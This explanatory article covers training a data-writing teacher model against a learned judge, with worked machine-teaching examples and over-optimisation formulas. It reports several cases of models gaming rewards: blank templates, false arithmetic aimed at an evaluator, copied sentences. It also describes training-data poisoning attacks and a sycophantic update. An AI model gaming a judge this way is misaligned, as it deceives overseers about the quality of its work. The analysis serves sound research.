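# Training a model to write another model's training data under a learned judge

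## The training loop and its three possible rewards

Synthetic data is training data that an AI model wrote, in whole or in part. Developers of language models now use it at most stages of their work. In *Lecture 7* of an online course on post-training (the training that follows a model's first pass over web text), Lambert dates this change to models of GPT-4's class, because earlier models were too unreliable to write or check data. In the simplest arrangement, developers train a weaker model on a strong model's answers to a list of prompts and leave the strong model unchanged.

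A newer arrangement also trains the model that writes the data. This model, the teacher, writes data that a second model, the student, trains on. The judge, a third model, is learned and scores the data, and its scores serve as the teacher's reward. Papers also call the teacher a generator, rephraser, conjecturer, challenger or proposer, and the student a solver, reasoner or target model. Developers run the loop to improve the student, but the judge scores only the text, so the teacher's scores can keep rising while the student fails to improve or gets worse.

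### One run, step by step

Suppose a developer wants a small model to improve at school mathematics. The developer prompts the teacher to write an exercise with its answer, and samples 64 of them. The judge marks each exercise from 0 to 10. A training step then changes the teacher's weights so that exercises like the high-scoring ones become more probable. The teacher writes 64 more, and the cycle repeats, perhaps a few hundred times. Finally the teacher writes a dataset and the student trains on it. (In some systems the student trains along the way.)

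The student usually learns by supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts its weights to raise the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in a fixed text, given the tokens before it. This applies to every token in the text, so the procedure trains the student to produce the wrong answers in the data just as much as the right ones.

The teacher has no target text. It learns by reinforcement learning: the model produces outputs, each output gets a number called the reward, and the update favours outputs with better rewards. Policy-gradient methods do this by giving each output a weight, the advantage, which is positive if the output did better than expected and negative if it did worse. The update pushes the output's probability up or down in proportion. A popular method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), takes its expectation from the other outputs in the same group:

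advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four exercises get marks of 6, 7, 7 and 8, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Marks of 6.99, 7.00, 7.00 and 7.01 give the same advantages, so a difference of a hundredth of a mark changes the teacher as much as a difference of a whole mark. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists this magnification among the causes of trouble in image generators, and the arithmetic is the same for text. Some methods don't divide by the standard deviation. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) only subtracts the average reward of the other outputs, which keeps small differences small.

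A judge can be a reward model, which developers fine-tune on human comparisons to output a score, or an ordinary language model with a marking scheme in its prompt. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "judge" only for evaluators like these, which aren't guaranteed to be right, and "verifier" for those that are, such as proof checkers. Judges are attractive because they are cheaper than human labelers. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs between one and ten dollars or more, and a model's label less than a cent.

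Judges also have consistent biases. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 150 cases in which length, formatting or tone could mislead a judge. GPT-4o-Mini preferred the right answer in 24% of the length cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 28% of the formatting cases. Written marking criteria raised those figures to 66% and 74%. The numbers are rough because there were only 50 cases of each type, but 24% is far below the 50% expected by chance. When a judge's errors run in a consistent direction, the teacher can learn to produce what the judge wrongly prefers, whereas random errors would add noise to its training.

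### The KL penalty and Goodhart's law

Nothing described so far keeps the teacher's output recognisable as mathematics. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The teacher's reward becomes

judge's score − β × KL(teacher now ‖ teacher at the start)

where β sets the price of moving. To estimate the divergence, developers take texts that the current teacher writes and average how much more probable they are under the current teacher than under the original, on a logarithmic scale. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, derives what a teacher would look like if training reached the optimum: the probability of each text would be its original probability times exp(score/β), rescaled so that everything sums to one. With β at 1, an extra mark multiplies a text's odds against a rival by about 2.7.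 With β at 0.1 the factor is about 22,000.

The penalty limits how far the teacher moves from the original teacher but not in which direction, so a bad habit that the original already showed now and then can grow while adding little to the penalty. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports a case of this kind, in which a model was rewarded for the share of its sentences that a checker found supported by source passages. The model raised its reward by copying sentences from the sources. The paper reports that KL penalties and penalties on copying only moved the model to other shortcuts.

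Sundaram and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient at 0.001, which is low. Several developers of agents (models that act over many steps with tools) have dropped the penalty entirely; Lambert cites the GLM-5 and Kimi recipes. In a recipe from Lambert's own group, a small penalty made training collapses milder but lowered the reward, and the final version had no penalty. These recipes are probably a poor precedent for loops with a learned judge. Lambert says the penalty matters less now because rewards from a verification program are much less prone than reward models to the problem it is meant to prevent.

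An older name for this problem is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Lambert's *Lecture 9* gives the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In a training loop, the measure is a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the true objective. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in a way that does not serve its purpose. Over-optimisation means training against the proxy past the point where the true objective begins to fall.

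Over-optimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh ones. An over-optimised model does well on fresh examples too, as long as the same judge marks them, so testing on held-out data will not expose the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a run in which a model's reward came from an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions. Accuracy improved at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had found ways to get a "Yes" from the evaluator for incorrect solutions.

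### Two objectives

The 64 exercises are x₁ to x₆₄, and s is the judge's score. The student is θ before training and Train(θ, data) afterwards, and P is the student's performance on real tasks. E is the average over the datasets the teacher might write.

| | Judge's score of the data | Student's performance after training |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher maximises | E[ (s(x₁) + … + s(x₆₄)) / 64 ] | E[ P(Train(θ, {x₁, …, x₆₄})) ] |
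| What receives a reward | each exercise | the whole dataset |
| Price of one reward | one call to the judge | one training run and one test |

The left-hand objective is the sum of the exercises' separate scores, so 64 copies of an exercise with the top score would reach the highest possible total, even though a student would learn almost nothing from the last 63. The right-hand objective depends on the exercises jointly, so an exercise on adding fractions may be worth little without one on common denominators. Only the right-hand objective includes the student θ. A dataset that helps a beginner may be useless to a stronger model, but s is the same for both.

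The main reason to train on the left-hand objective is that it takes less compute. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026) states the right-hand objective and notes that a direct approach yields only one reward per full run of student training, which could require thousands of times more compute than ordinary reinforcement learning on a language model. Sundaram and colleagues ran a version of this direct approach. For each step of teacher training, they drew four datasets of 64 exercises and trained four students on each, for up to 200 steps, or as many as 3,200 student trainings. Even with a small model of three billion parameters and student trainings that started at only ten updates each, one run used 32 high-end GPUs for 48 to 60 hours. Sundaram and colleagues call the use of proxies elsewhere in the field a "pragmatic simplification", which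 seems fair.

### Three rewards for the teacher

The reward that takes the least compute is the judge's score of the text. *RePro* (2025), a system for rewriting web pages, calculates its teacher's reward without using a student. It rewards the teacher for how much higher a quality model scores the new page than the old one, and for keeping the original's meaning, structure and length.

A compromise is to let the student attempt each exercise and base the reward on the solve rate, the share of attempts marked correct. Sundaram and colleagues built such a teacher for comparison. It earned 1 minus the solve rate over 32 attempts, so an exercise solved 8 times earned it 0.75, but it earned nothing for an exercise the student never solved. Where no trusted answer exists, disagreement among the student's own answers can replace the solve rate. The student makes these attempts before training on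 the exercise, so either measure shows only how hard the exercise is for it now, and whether training on it would help is a guess. For example, an exercise with a misprinted answer earns the teacher 0.97 if the student matches that answer once in 32 attempts by luck.

Difficulty can also come from the wrong source. *Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) audited reproductions of an earlier system that trains search agents with a solve-rate reward. The system's teacher was supposed to write "multi-hop" questions, which need facts from several documents. But it wrote more than 80% of the questions labeled multi-hop without searching, and the answer to most questions was already in the starting passage.

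The third possibility is a grounded reward, in which the teacher receives the change in the student's score on real tasks after the student trains on the data. This reward comes closest to the right-hand column of the table, but it still depends on which tasks the developer picks and how long the student trains before the test. Some developers instead use influence, which estimates how much training on one example would change the student. This avoids a separate training run for each reward.

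Systems from 2026 mostly combine these rewards. For pretraining text, *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) adds a judge's quality score, a reward for staying faithful to the source and an estimate of influence, weighted 1, 1 and 3. In mathematics, *SynCo* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the exercise's quality, the reliability of its answer and a solve-rate term that peaks when the student sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Because the terms are multiplied, a high solve-rate term cannot make up for an unreliable answer. The student averaged 72.4% over eight benchmarks before this training, 75.9% with exercises from a fixed teacher, and 78.7% when the teacher was trained too.

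*Explorer-Zero* (2026) sets long tasks for agents and bases the teacher's reward on eight attempts by the student. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) lists task generators for tool use, search and operating ordinary software. Yu, Mou and colleagues sorted the literature and found that most of this work keeps to domains where a program can check the answer. In less checkable domains, training has to rely more on the judge.

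### Where failure can enter

The judge may score an item wrongly. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes a case in which a model was learning to propose scientific ideas. The judge compared each idea with the abstract of a real paper and decided whether they matched. The model began to submit blank templates with a line saying that the answer would go there. The judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract, found that it matched, and awarded full marks. The average reward stayed near zero for six epochs, then rose to nearly 1.0 by the eleventh. People found the exploit by reading the outputs that had earned full marks.

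When the output is training data, an error like this reaches the student. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) trains a teacher to write false claims that the student, a detector, will find hard to catch. When the teacher was rewarded only for evading the detector, it found a shortcut that put wrong labels into the detector's training data. The fix was to withhold that reward from any claim that did not contradict its source text.

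A judge that reads items one at a time can score each one correctly but cannot penalise repetition across the set. For example, 64 sound exercises about the area of a rectangular garden can each deserve a 9. The teacher's output may then narrow to a few kinds of item, which is called diversity collapse. Yu, Mou and colleagues expect this narrowing to favour clean, familiar tasks over rare and demanding ones, since the teacher samples items to which it already assigns high probability.

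The teacher's text can also affect the student in ways that the reward doesn't measure. Thrush and colleagues trained a teacher to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that GPT-2, a small older model, ended up with the image of a QR code in its weights after training on the paraphrases. They aimed for that result and used a reward computed from the student's weights. Whether a teacher would produce comparable side effects by accident, under an ordinary judge, is a different and harder question, but a score for the quality of a paraphrase leaves much of its effect on the student undetermined.

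The final test is the last safeguard, and it fails if it has the same biases as the judge. Lambert recounts how models with seven billion parameters appeared to beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark scored by a language model, partly because language models give long answers higher scores. AlpacaEval's maintainers later added a correction for length. A teacher trained under a judge with the same bias would produce a student that does well on the uncorrected test because its answers are long.

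Human testers can also share a blind spot with the reward. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on offline benchmarks, and users in trial comparisons preferred it to the previous version. Expert testers said that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI withdrew the update three days after release.

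## What machine teaching theory predicts: a worked case

Machine teaching is the study of choosing training data so that a known learner ends up with a chosen result. The theory describes a teacher that maximises the student's performance after training. Its learners are far simpler than language models, and in the simplest cases you can work out by hand both the best dataset and the one a judge would favour.

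Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. An input is positive if it is at least 0.3, and negative otherwise. The student is not given this threshold. It uses the midpoint between the largest negative and the smallest positive in its training examples as its estimate. A teacher who knows the threshold can give the student two examples, 0.299 (negative) and 0.301 (positive), and the student's estimate will be exactly 0.3.

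*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses nearly the same case to show how much a teacher can reduce the number of examples a student needs. A student that learns from random labelled inputs needs on the order of 1,000 of them to place its threshold to within 0.001. If the student can choose which inputs to have labelled, it needs about ten, because each label halves the range where the threshold could lie. If a teacher chooses the examples, the student needs only two, whatever the required accuracy.

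### Teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, gave the field its basic measure. Take a class C of rules that the student might hold, and one rule c in it. A teaching sequence for c is a list of labelled examples that fits c and no other rule in the class. The teaching dimension of C is the length of the shortest such list for whichever rule needs the longest one:

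TD(C) = max over rules c of (min length of a teaching sequence for c)

If inputs and thresholds are both multiples of 0.001, the class of thresholds has teaching dimension 2. For example, labeling 0.299 negative and 0.300 positive leaves only one possible threshold.

Some simple classes are much harder to teach. Goldman and Kearns describe one in which one rule labels every input positive and each of the others labels exactly one input negative. To teach the all-positive rule, the teacher has to show every input, because each example rules out only one of the others. If that rule is dropped from the class, the teaching dimension falls to 1, because showing the one input a rule labels negative is enough to identify it.

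Goldman and Kearns also required a teaching sequence to work for any student whose rule fits the examples. They wanted to exclude collusion, in which teacher and student agree on a code that conveys the answer through the choice of inputs, regardless of the labels. The requirement also makes teaching more robust. The examples 0 and 0.6 lead the halfway student to the correct threshold of 0.3, as do 0.299 and 0.301. But a student that puts its threshold at the smallest positive example would choose 0.6 from the first pair and misclassify 30% of inputs. With the second pair, every threshold student that fits the examples is within 0.001 of the correct threshold.

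### The two-level problem and its hostile twin

Most machine learners do not keep a list of surviving rules. They minimise some measure of error on their data and return one model. Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, therefore turned teaching into an optimisation problem, in which the teacher picks the dataset that minimises the student's loss plus the effort of teaching. Zhu and colleagues later gave it this general form:

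choose D to minimise Risk(θ̂) + η × Cost(D), where θ̂ is the model that the student learns from D

Researchers call the problem two-level, or bilevel, because the student's training is itself an optimisation and acts as a constraint on the teacher's. Teaching dimension is the special case in which the teacher minimises the number of examples and the risk is infinite unless the student has identified the target.

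The cost term can describe a weakness of the student. In one of Zhu's examples, the learner has trouble telling similar inputs apart, so the cost of a pair is c divided by the distance between its two inputs. The best pair is then exactly c apart. With c at 0.1 and a threshold of 0.3, the teacher should show 0.25 and 0.35. A preference for clearer examples can therefore be sound, provided the pair stays centred on the threshold.

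In *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu (2015) applied the same form to an attacker who alters someone else's training data. The risk is the distance between the learned model and the one the attacker wants, and the cost is the size of the alterations. They describe "a direct mapping from teacher to attacker", and the mathematics is the same apart from the target.

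One of their experiments used the number of days each year that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen, from 1900 to 2000. An ordinary regression line falls by about 0.1 days a year, a sign of warming, and the fictitious attacker wanted to flatten it. The best attack adjusted every year's figure when they penalized the sum of squared changes, but altered only one year, by a large amount, when they penalized the sum of absolute changes. In another experiment, on 1,600 wines, they altered the measured features so that a classifier would predict quality almost entirely from alcohol content. The computed attack reached its target with changes of size 370 on their scale, compared with 515 for a simple heuristic.

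An attacker in the threshold case might want the student to learn a threshold of 0.5. It can use any negative and positive example that add up to 1, such as 0.1 and 0.9, which are both correctly labeled. Zhu and colleagues distinguish an honest teacher, who must label every item correctly, from a lying one. An honest teacher can pick any negative from 0 up to 0.3 and any positive from 0.3 to 1. The lowest threshold it can produce is (0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.15, and the highest is just under (0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.65. At the upper end the student misclassifies nearly 35% of inputs, although all of these datasets would pass a check that every label is correct.

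An honest teacher has much less power if it does not control the whole dataset. If the student already has correct examples at 0.28 and 0.31, further correct examples move the threshold only if they lie between those two, and they can only move it within the range 0.29 to 0.305. This protection comes from the halfway rule, and neural networks do not have it. Researchers have built clean-label poisons that work even when mixed into a much larger clean dataset.

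### A judge that rewards clear cases

Now the teacher has a judge instead of any knowledge of the student. The judge rewards clear examples by giving higher scores to items farther from 0.3. Many people would choose textbook examples in much the same way.

| Negative and positive example | Judge's average score | Student's threshold | Inputs misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.299 and 0.301 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0% |
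| 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 0 and 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 0.29 and 1 | 0.355 | 0.645 | 34.5% |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% |

If the teacher has to write one example of each kind, the pair 0 and 1 gets the most reward, and the perfect pair at the top of the table gets almost none. Given 0 and 1, the student puts its threshold at 0.5 and gets everything from 0.3 up to 0.5 wrong, which is 20% of uniformly distributed inputs.

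The average score of a pair is half the gap between the two examples, and the student's threshold is their midpoint. Up to a score of 0.3, the teacher can widen the gap and keep the midpoint at the correct threshold. Above 0.3 it can't, because no negative example lies below 0. A score of 0.4, for example, requires a gap of 0.8, which puts the midpoint at 0.4 or higher. In general, the error is at least the score minus 0.3. This is a simple case of over-optimisation. A developer who tested the student at the third row would see a judge's score 300 times that of the first row and no loss of accuracy, and might reasonably conclude that the judge was safe to train against.

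The result is also worse than not training the teacher. A student trained on 64 correctly labeled inputs drawn uniformly at random misclassifies about 0.8% of inputs on average, because some of the 64 will probably fall close to the threshold.

The outcome would have been worse without the requirement to include both labels. The highest-scoring item is 1, with a score of 0.7, so the highest-scoring dataset would be 64 copies of it. Every threshold from 0 to 1 fits that dataset, so the student would learn nothing about the threshold. Requiring at least one negative changes little. The teacher writes one 0 and 63 copies of 1, for an average score of 0.694, and the student estimates the threshold as 0.5.

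### Why separate scores lead to a single item

The repetition does not come from this judge's poor taste. Let p(x) be the probability that the teacher writes item x, and s(x) the judge's score for it. The expected score per item is

J(p) = Σ p(x) s(x)

which is a weighted average of the scores. An average cannot exceed the highest score, and it reaches the highest score only if all the weight is on items that have it. In mathematical terms, J is linear in p, so it has a maximum at a corner of the space of distributions, where one item has probability 1. Such a distribution is a point mass.

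A better judge would not remove the problem. Suppose it rewarded examples for lying close to the threshold, which is the right criterion for this student. The highest-scoring example would be 0.3 itself, labelled positive, so the teacher would write it sixty-four times and the student would still have no negative example.

The student's performance does not behave like an average. Let the teacher write only 0.299, with probability q, and 0.301, with probability 1 − q. The clear-case judge gives 0.001 to both, so the expected score is 0.001 whatever q is. But the student needs at least one of each, and the chance that n independent items include both is

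1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ

This chance is zero if the teacher always writes the same item, and highest when q is one half. Its maximum is 50% for two items and nearly 100% for 64.

The same reasoning covers a reward based on the solve rate, as long as the student stays fixed while the teacher trains, because each question's reward still doesn't depend on the other questions. Training the student between rounds of teacher training changes which question earns the most reward, and the teacher may then switch to that question. The argument fails if one item's score depends on the others, for example if the developer subtracts a penalty for each near-duplicate in the batch. Then J is no longer linear, and a mixture can maximize it.

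### What the KL penalty changes

Lambert's formula for the optimum under a KL penalty follows in a few lines. With p₀ as its starting distribution, the teacher maximises

Σ p(x) s(x) − β Σ p(x) log( p(x) / p₀(x) )

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) adds a multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, then sets the derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero:

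s(x) − β ( log( p(x) / p₀(x) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives log p(x) = log p₀(x) + s(x)/β + constant, so p(x) is proportional to p₀(x) × exp(s(x)/β). The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects it to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to control theory from the 2000s, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

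In the threshold case, let the teacher start by writing inputs uniformly, and let it train to the optimum under the clear-case judge. It writes 64 items:

| β | Share of items that are negative | Expected items within 0.05 of the threshold | Chance that all 64 are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30% | 6.4 | negligible |
| 1 | 26% | 4.8 | negligible |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 0.07 | 33% |
| 0.01 | practically 0% | practically 0 | practically 100% |

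At β = 1, the penalty nearly cancels the judge's influence, and the student learns almost as well as it would from random data. At β = 0.1, a third of the datasets contain no negative examples. Most of the others contain one or two, so the student's threshold depends on where a couple of items happened to fall. A penalty strong enough to protect the student from this judge would limit a good judge's influence just as much.

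Only the ratio s/β matters. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so the β used in one system is a poor guide to the right β for another unless their rewards have similar ranges.

As β approaches zero, the distribution becomes a point mass again. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on image generators, proves this for a reward with a single highest-scoring output by showing that the probability of every other output, relative to that one, approaches zero.

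The formula predicts a more varied teacher when items' scores tie. If a judge can only pass or fail an item, the formula keeps the passing items in their original proportions, and a small β filters the failures out of the starting distribution. The teacher would then be as varied as the passing items. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a neural network with a limited number of weights may be unable to represent this filtered distribution exactly. Among the distributions it can represent, a small β favours whichever has the fewest failures, even if it covers only a handful of outputs. The paper's prediction is qualitative, and developers have since seen question-writing teachers narrow in practice.

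### When the teacher has the wrong student in mind

A judge that scores items by their distance from the threshold has no model of the student, and having one helps only if the model is right. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with ridge regression, which fits a line but pulls its slope towards zero by an amount that depends on a setting λ. From one example (x, y), the student learns the slope xy/(x² + λ).

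Suppose the true slope is 1 and the student's λ is 2. The correct example (1, 1) teaches a slope of 1/3. To teach a slope of 1, the teacher has to show (1, 3). That label is false, but the student's shrinkage cancels the exaggeration. If the teacher wrongly assumes that λ is 1, it will show (1, 2), and the student will learn a slope of 2/3. A judge that checked whether labels were correct would reject (1, 3), even though it is the only one of the three examples that teaches the true slope.

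Repetition also helps this student, which learns a slope of 64/66, or about 0.97, from 64 copies of the correct example (1, 1). *Know Thy Student* (Wang, Wu and Goodman, 2022) uses in its experiments a result that the smallest teaching set for a support vector machine, a kind of linear classifier, can consist entirely of identical examples. So variety in a dataset is not good in itself, and a judge that always rewarded it would be relying on another unsupported assumption about the learner.

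The threshold case goes wrong in a similar way if the student can learn a broader kind of rule, in which the positives fill some interval that may end before 1. Given a negative at 0.299 and a positive at 0.301, the student might label only inputs very close to 0.301 as positive, and misclassify almost 70% of inputs. It needs a third example, a positive at 1, which is the item the clear-case judge rates highest.

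The harm from a teacher's mistaken model of the student depends on what the mistake is about. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) studies a student that gives each rule a weight and multiplies that weight by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate, whenever an example contradicts the rule. Errors about the initial weights do limited damage. If the teacher has every weight right to within 20% and aims for a student error of 1%, the real error is at most 1.5%. But for any error about the learning rate, there are tasks on which the student ends up wrong at least half the time.

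In the experiments by Devidze and colleagues, the main reason was that the teacher stopped at the wrong moment. A teacher who believes η is 1 expects one contradiction to eliminate a rule. If η is really 0.1, each contradiction leaves the rule with 90% of its weight, and it takes 44 contradictions to bring the weight below 1%. Devidze and colleagues suggest deciding when to stop from the student's measured progress rather than from the teacher's estimate.

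*Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) proves that if a teacher knows nothing about how the student represents the world and never interacts with it, the teacher can do no better than giving it random examples. If the teacher can interact with the student, it can efficiently find a good approximation to the smallest teaching set. A teacher that trains only against a judge is in the non-interactive case, since it gets no information from the student. However, the theorem assumes complete ignorance, which overstates the difficulty for language models. Teacher and student often have similar architectures and are trained on much of the same web text, so a text that is informative to one has some chance of being informative to the other.

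Other work shows that a little interaction may be enough. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu et al., 2017) has the teacher query the student to estimate its state, and works out how many queries and examples this takes. Wang and colleagues let a teacher ask a ridge regression student five test questions before writing its lesson. The student's error was then minimal, whereas it could become arbitrarily large if the teacher guessed λ. The questions made no difference for support vector machines on cleanly separable data, because every method taught the student to separate the classes.

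Even a rough model of the student can be good enough to improve teaching. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) reports an experiment in which people learned to sort items into two categories. Those who studied a training set computed from a simple model of human memory scored 72.5% on a test, against 69.8% for those who studied random examples, a small but statistically significant gain.

### Limits for language models

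Zhu called the teacher in this theory "almost omnipotent" because it knows the target, the rules the student can hold and how the student responds to any dataset. Nobody has that knowledge of a language model. A developer can interact with the model by training it and observing the result, but no formula like "halfway between the two nearest examples" predicts that result. Many developers may also train different students on the same published dataset, and Zhu and colleagues point out that no single dataset can in general teach several different students perfectly.

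The theory's guarantees also depend on the class of rules being small. If a student could hold any labelling of the 1,001 inputs between 0 and 1 in steps of a thousandth, the teaching dimension would be 1,001, because any input the teacher left out could have either label. Large neural networks are closer to this case than to the threshold student. They learn from incomplete data because their training favours some solutions over others that fit equally well, but the theory's guarantee covers any student consistent with the examples and does not take that tendency into account. *Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every class of rules, whether a finite number of examples is enough to teach it. The proof uses classes designed to encode the halting problem, so the result probably matters little for any particular model.

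Even with a known student, finding the best dataset is hard. Goldman and Kearns showed that finding the shortest teaching sequence is equivalent to minimum set cover. Each example eliminates a set of rival rules, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that eliminate them all. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance quickly. In robotics, *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) looks for the smallest set of demonstrations from which a learner could infer a goal. It uses a greedy approximation to set cover because there are too many sets to try them all, and each one requires a run of the learning algorithm. By comparison, there are about 10¹⁰² ways to pick 64 exercises from a pool of 1,000.

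Mei and Zhu avoided such searches by following gradients, which measure how small changes to the data affect the learned model. Their method needs data that can change by small amounts, which rules out text, and a convex learner, one whose training problem has no misleading local optima, which rules out neural networks. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Predictions over Discrete Inputs in Machine Teaching*, worked on categorical data, where a feature is either present or absent. They used gradients only to choose which features to change, then added the changed examples and retrained the student, repeating this until it made the prediction they wanted on a chosen case. The same procedure could correct a student's mistake or introduce one.

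## How training against a judge finds the judge's errors

The clear-case judge scored every example as intended, but its criterion was wrong for the student. Judges also make mistakes about the text itself, and a model trained against a judge tends to find the texts the judge gets wrong. The clearest demonstration is the collapse in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, where the model solves problems and has no student. Every problem has a known answer, so the judge's errors are easy to see.

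The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The model generated six solutions to each problem. An evaluator received each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes". In the main run, the evaluator was the same model with its current weights, and it had no access to the right answers. Accuracy still rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a control run that used the right answers for its reward.

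As training continued, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. In one problem from late in training, a customer orders two burgers at $3.20, two portions of fries at $1.90 and two milkshakes at $2.40, and wants to reach an $18 minimum. The order comes to $15, so the answer is $3. The model gave 12 as its answer before showing any working, put the order's total at $18, and then wrote 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. In other solutions, the model repeated the final answer many times or wrote that it was the only logical conclusion. The researchers compare this to acquiescence bias, survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever the question says.

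Using a frozen copy of the model as the evaluator worked about as well as using the live one. When two other small models, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, were the evaluators, accuracy began to decline even in runs of ordinary length.

### Why the top scores contain the most error

Suppose that exercises have a true worth that averages 5, with a standard deviation of 1. Judge A's score is the worth plus a random error of the same typical size. Judge B scores 99% of exercises exactly right, but gives a 10 to any exercise with a certain stock phrase in it. One exercise in 100 has the phrase, and those exercises are worth only 2. A developer samples some exercises and keeps the one with the top score. On average, the result is:

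| Exercises sampled | Judge A: score | Judge A: true worth | Judge B: score | Judge B: true worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| 64 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 4.8 |
| 256 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |

An exercise can come top under judge A by being good or by being lucky, and usually it is some of both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for normally distributed worth and independent normal errors that average zero:

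expected worth = average + (score − average) × Var(worth) / (Var(worth) + Var(error))

Here the two variances are equal, so half of the winner's lead over the average is error. The score overstates the improvement, but sampling more exercises still helps.

Judge B is more accurate on nearly every exercise but does much more damage. A batch of 64 has a 47% chance of containing the stock phrase, and an exercise with the phrase always wins. Once a batch has more than about a dozen exercises, enlarging it further raises the winner's score but lowers its true quality. A developer who tested judge B on a random sample would find it 99% accurate and might reasonably be satisfied.

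Unlike picking the highest-scoring exercise, reinforcement learning makes the teacher use the phrase more often. By the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, exercises with the phrase would rise from 1% of the teacher's output to 48% at β = 1 and 97% at β = 0.5.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and treats reward hacking as growth in the bias term. In these terms, judge A has only noise and judge B has only bias. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge and training exploited only six of them, after 68 to 478 steps. Training took longer to exploit biases that were less closely related to the task. This makes sense because a model has to produce a flawed text at least occasionally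 before the judge can reward it.

### The over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton wanted to measure how the true objective rises and falls during training, but human labels were too expensive. They instead used a reward model with six billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its gold score. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the model generated n responses and they kept the one the proxy scored highest.

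Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. With the original model's gold score set to zero, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit well:

best-of-n: gold score = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (a − b log d)

The constant a describes the early gain, and b how quickly it erodes. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Distances for the two methods aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning takes far more KL divergence to achieve the same gain. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted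 the results up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score kept rising for longer. More labels helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a language model with six billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, so the larger model did not over-optimise faster. A KL penalty worked like stopping early, because it kept the model from moving as far but did not improve the gold score at any given distance.

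Independent normal noise cannot make the gold score fall, as judge A's column illustrates. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. They also warn that the curves might stop holding once models can manipulate the judge.

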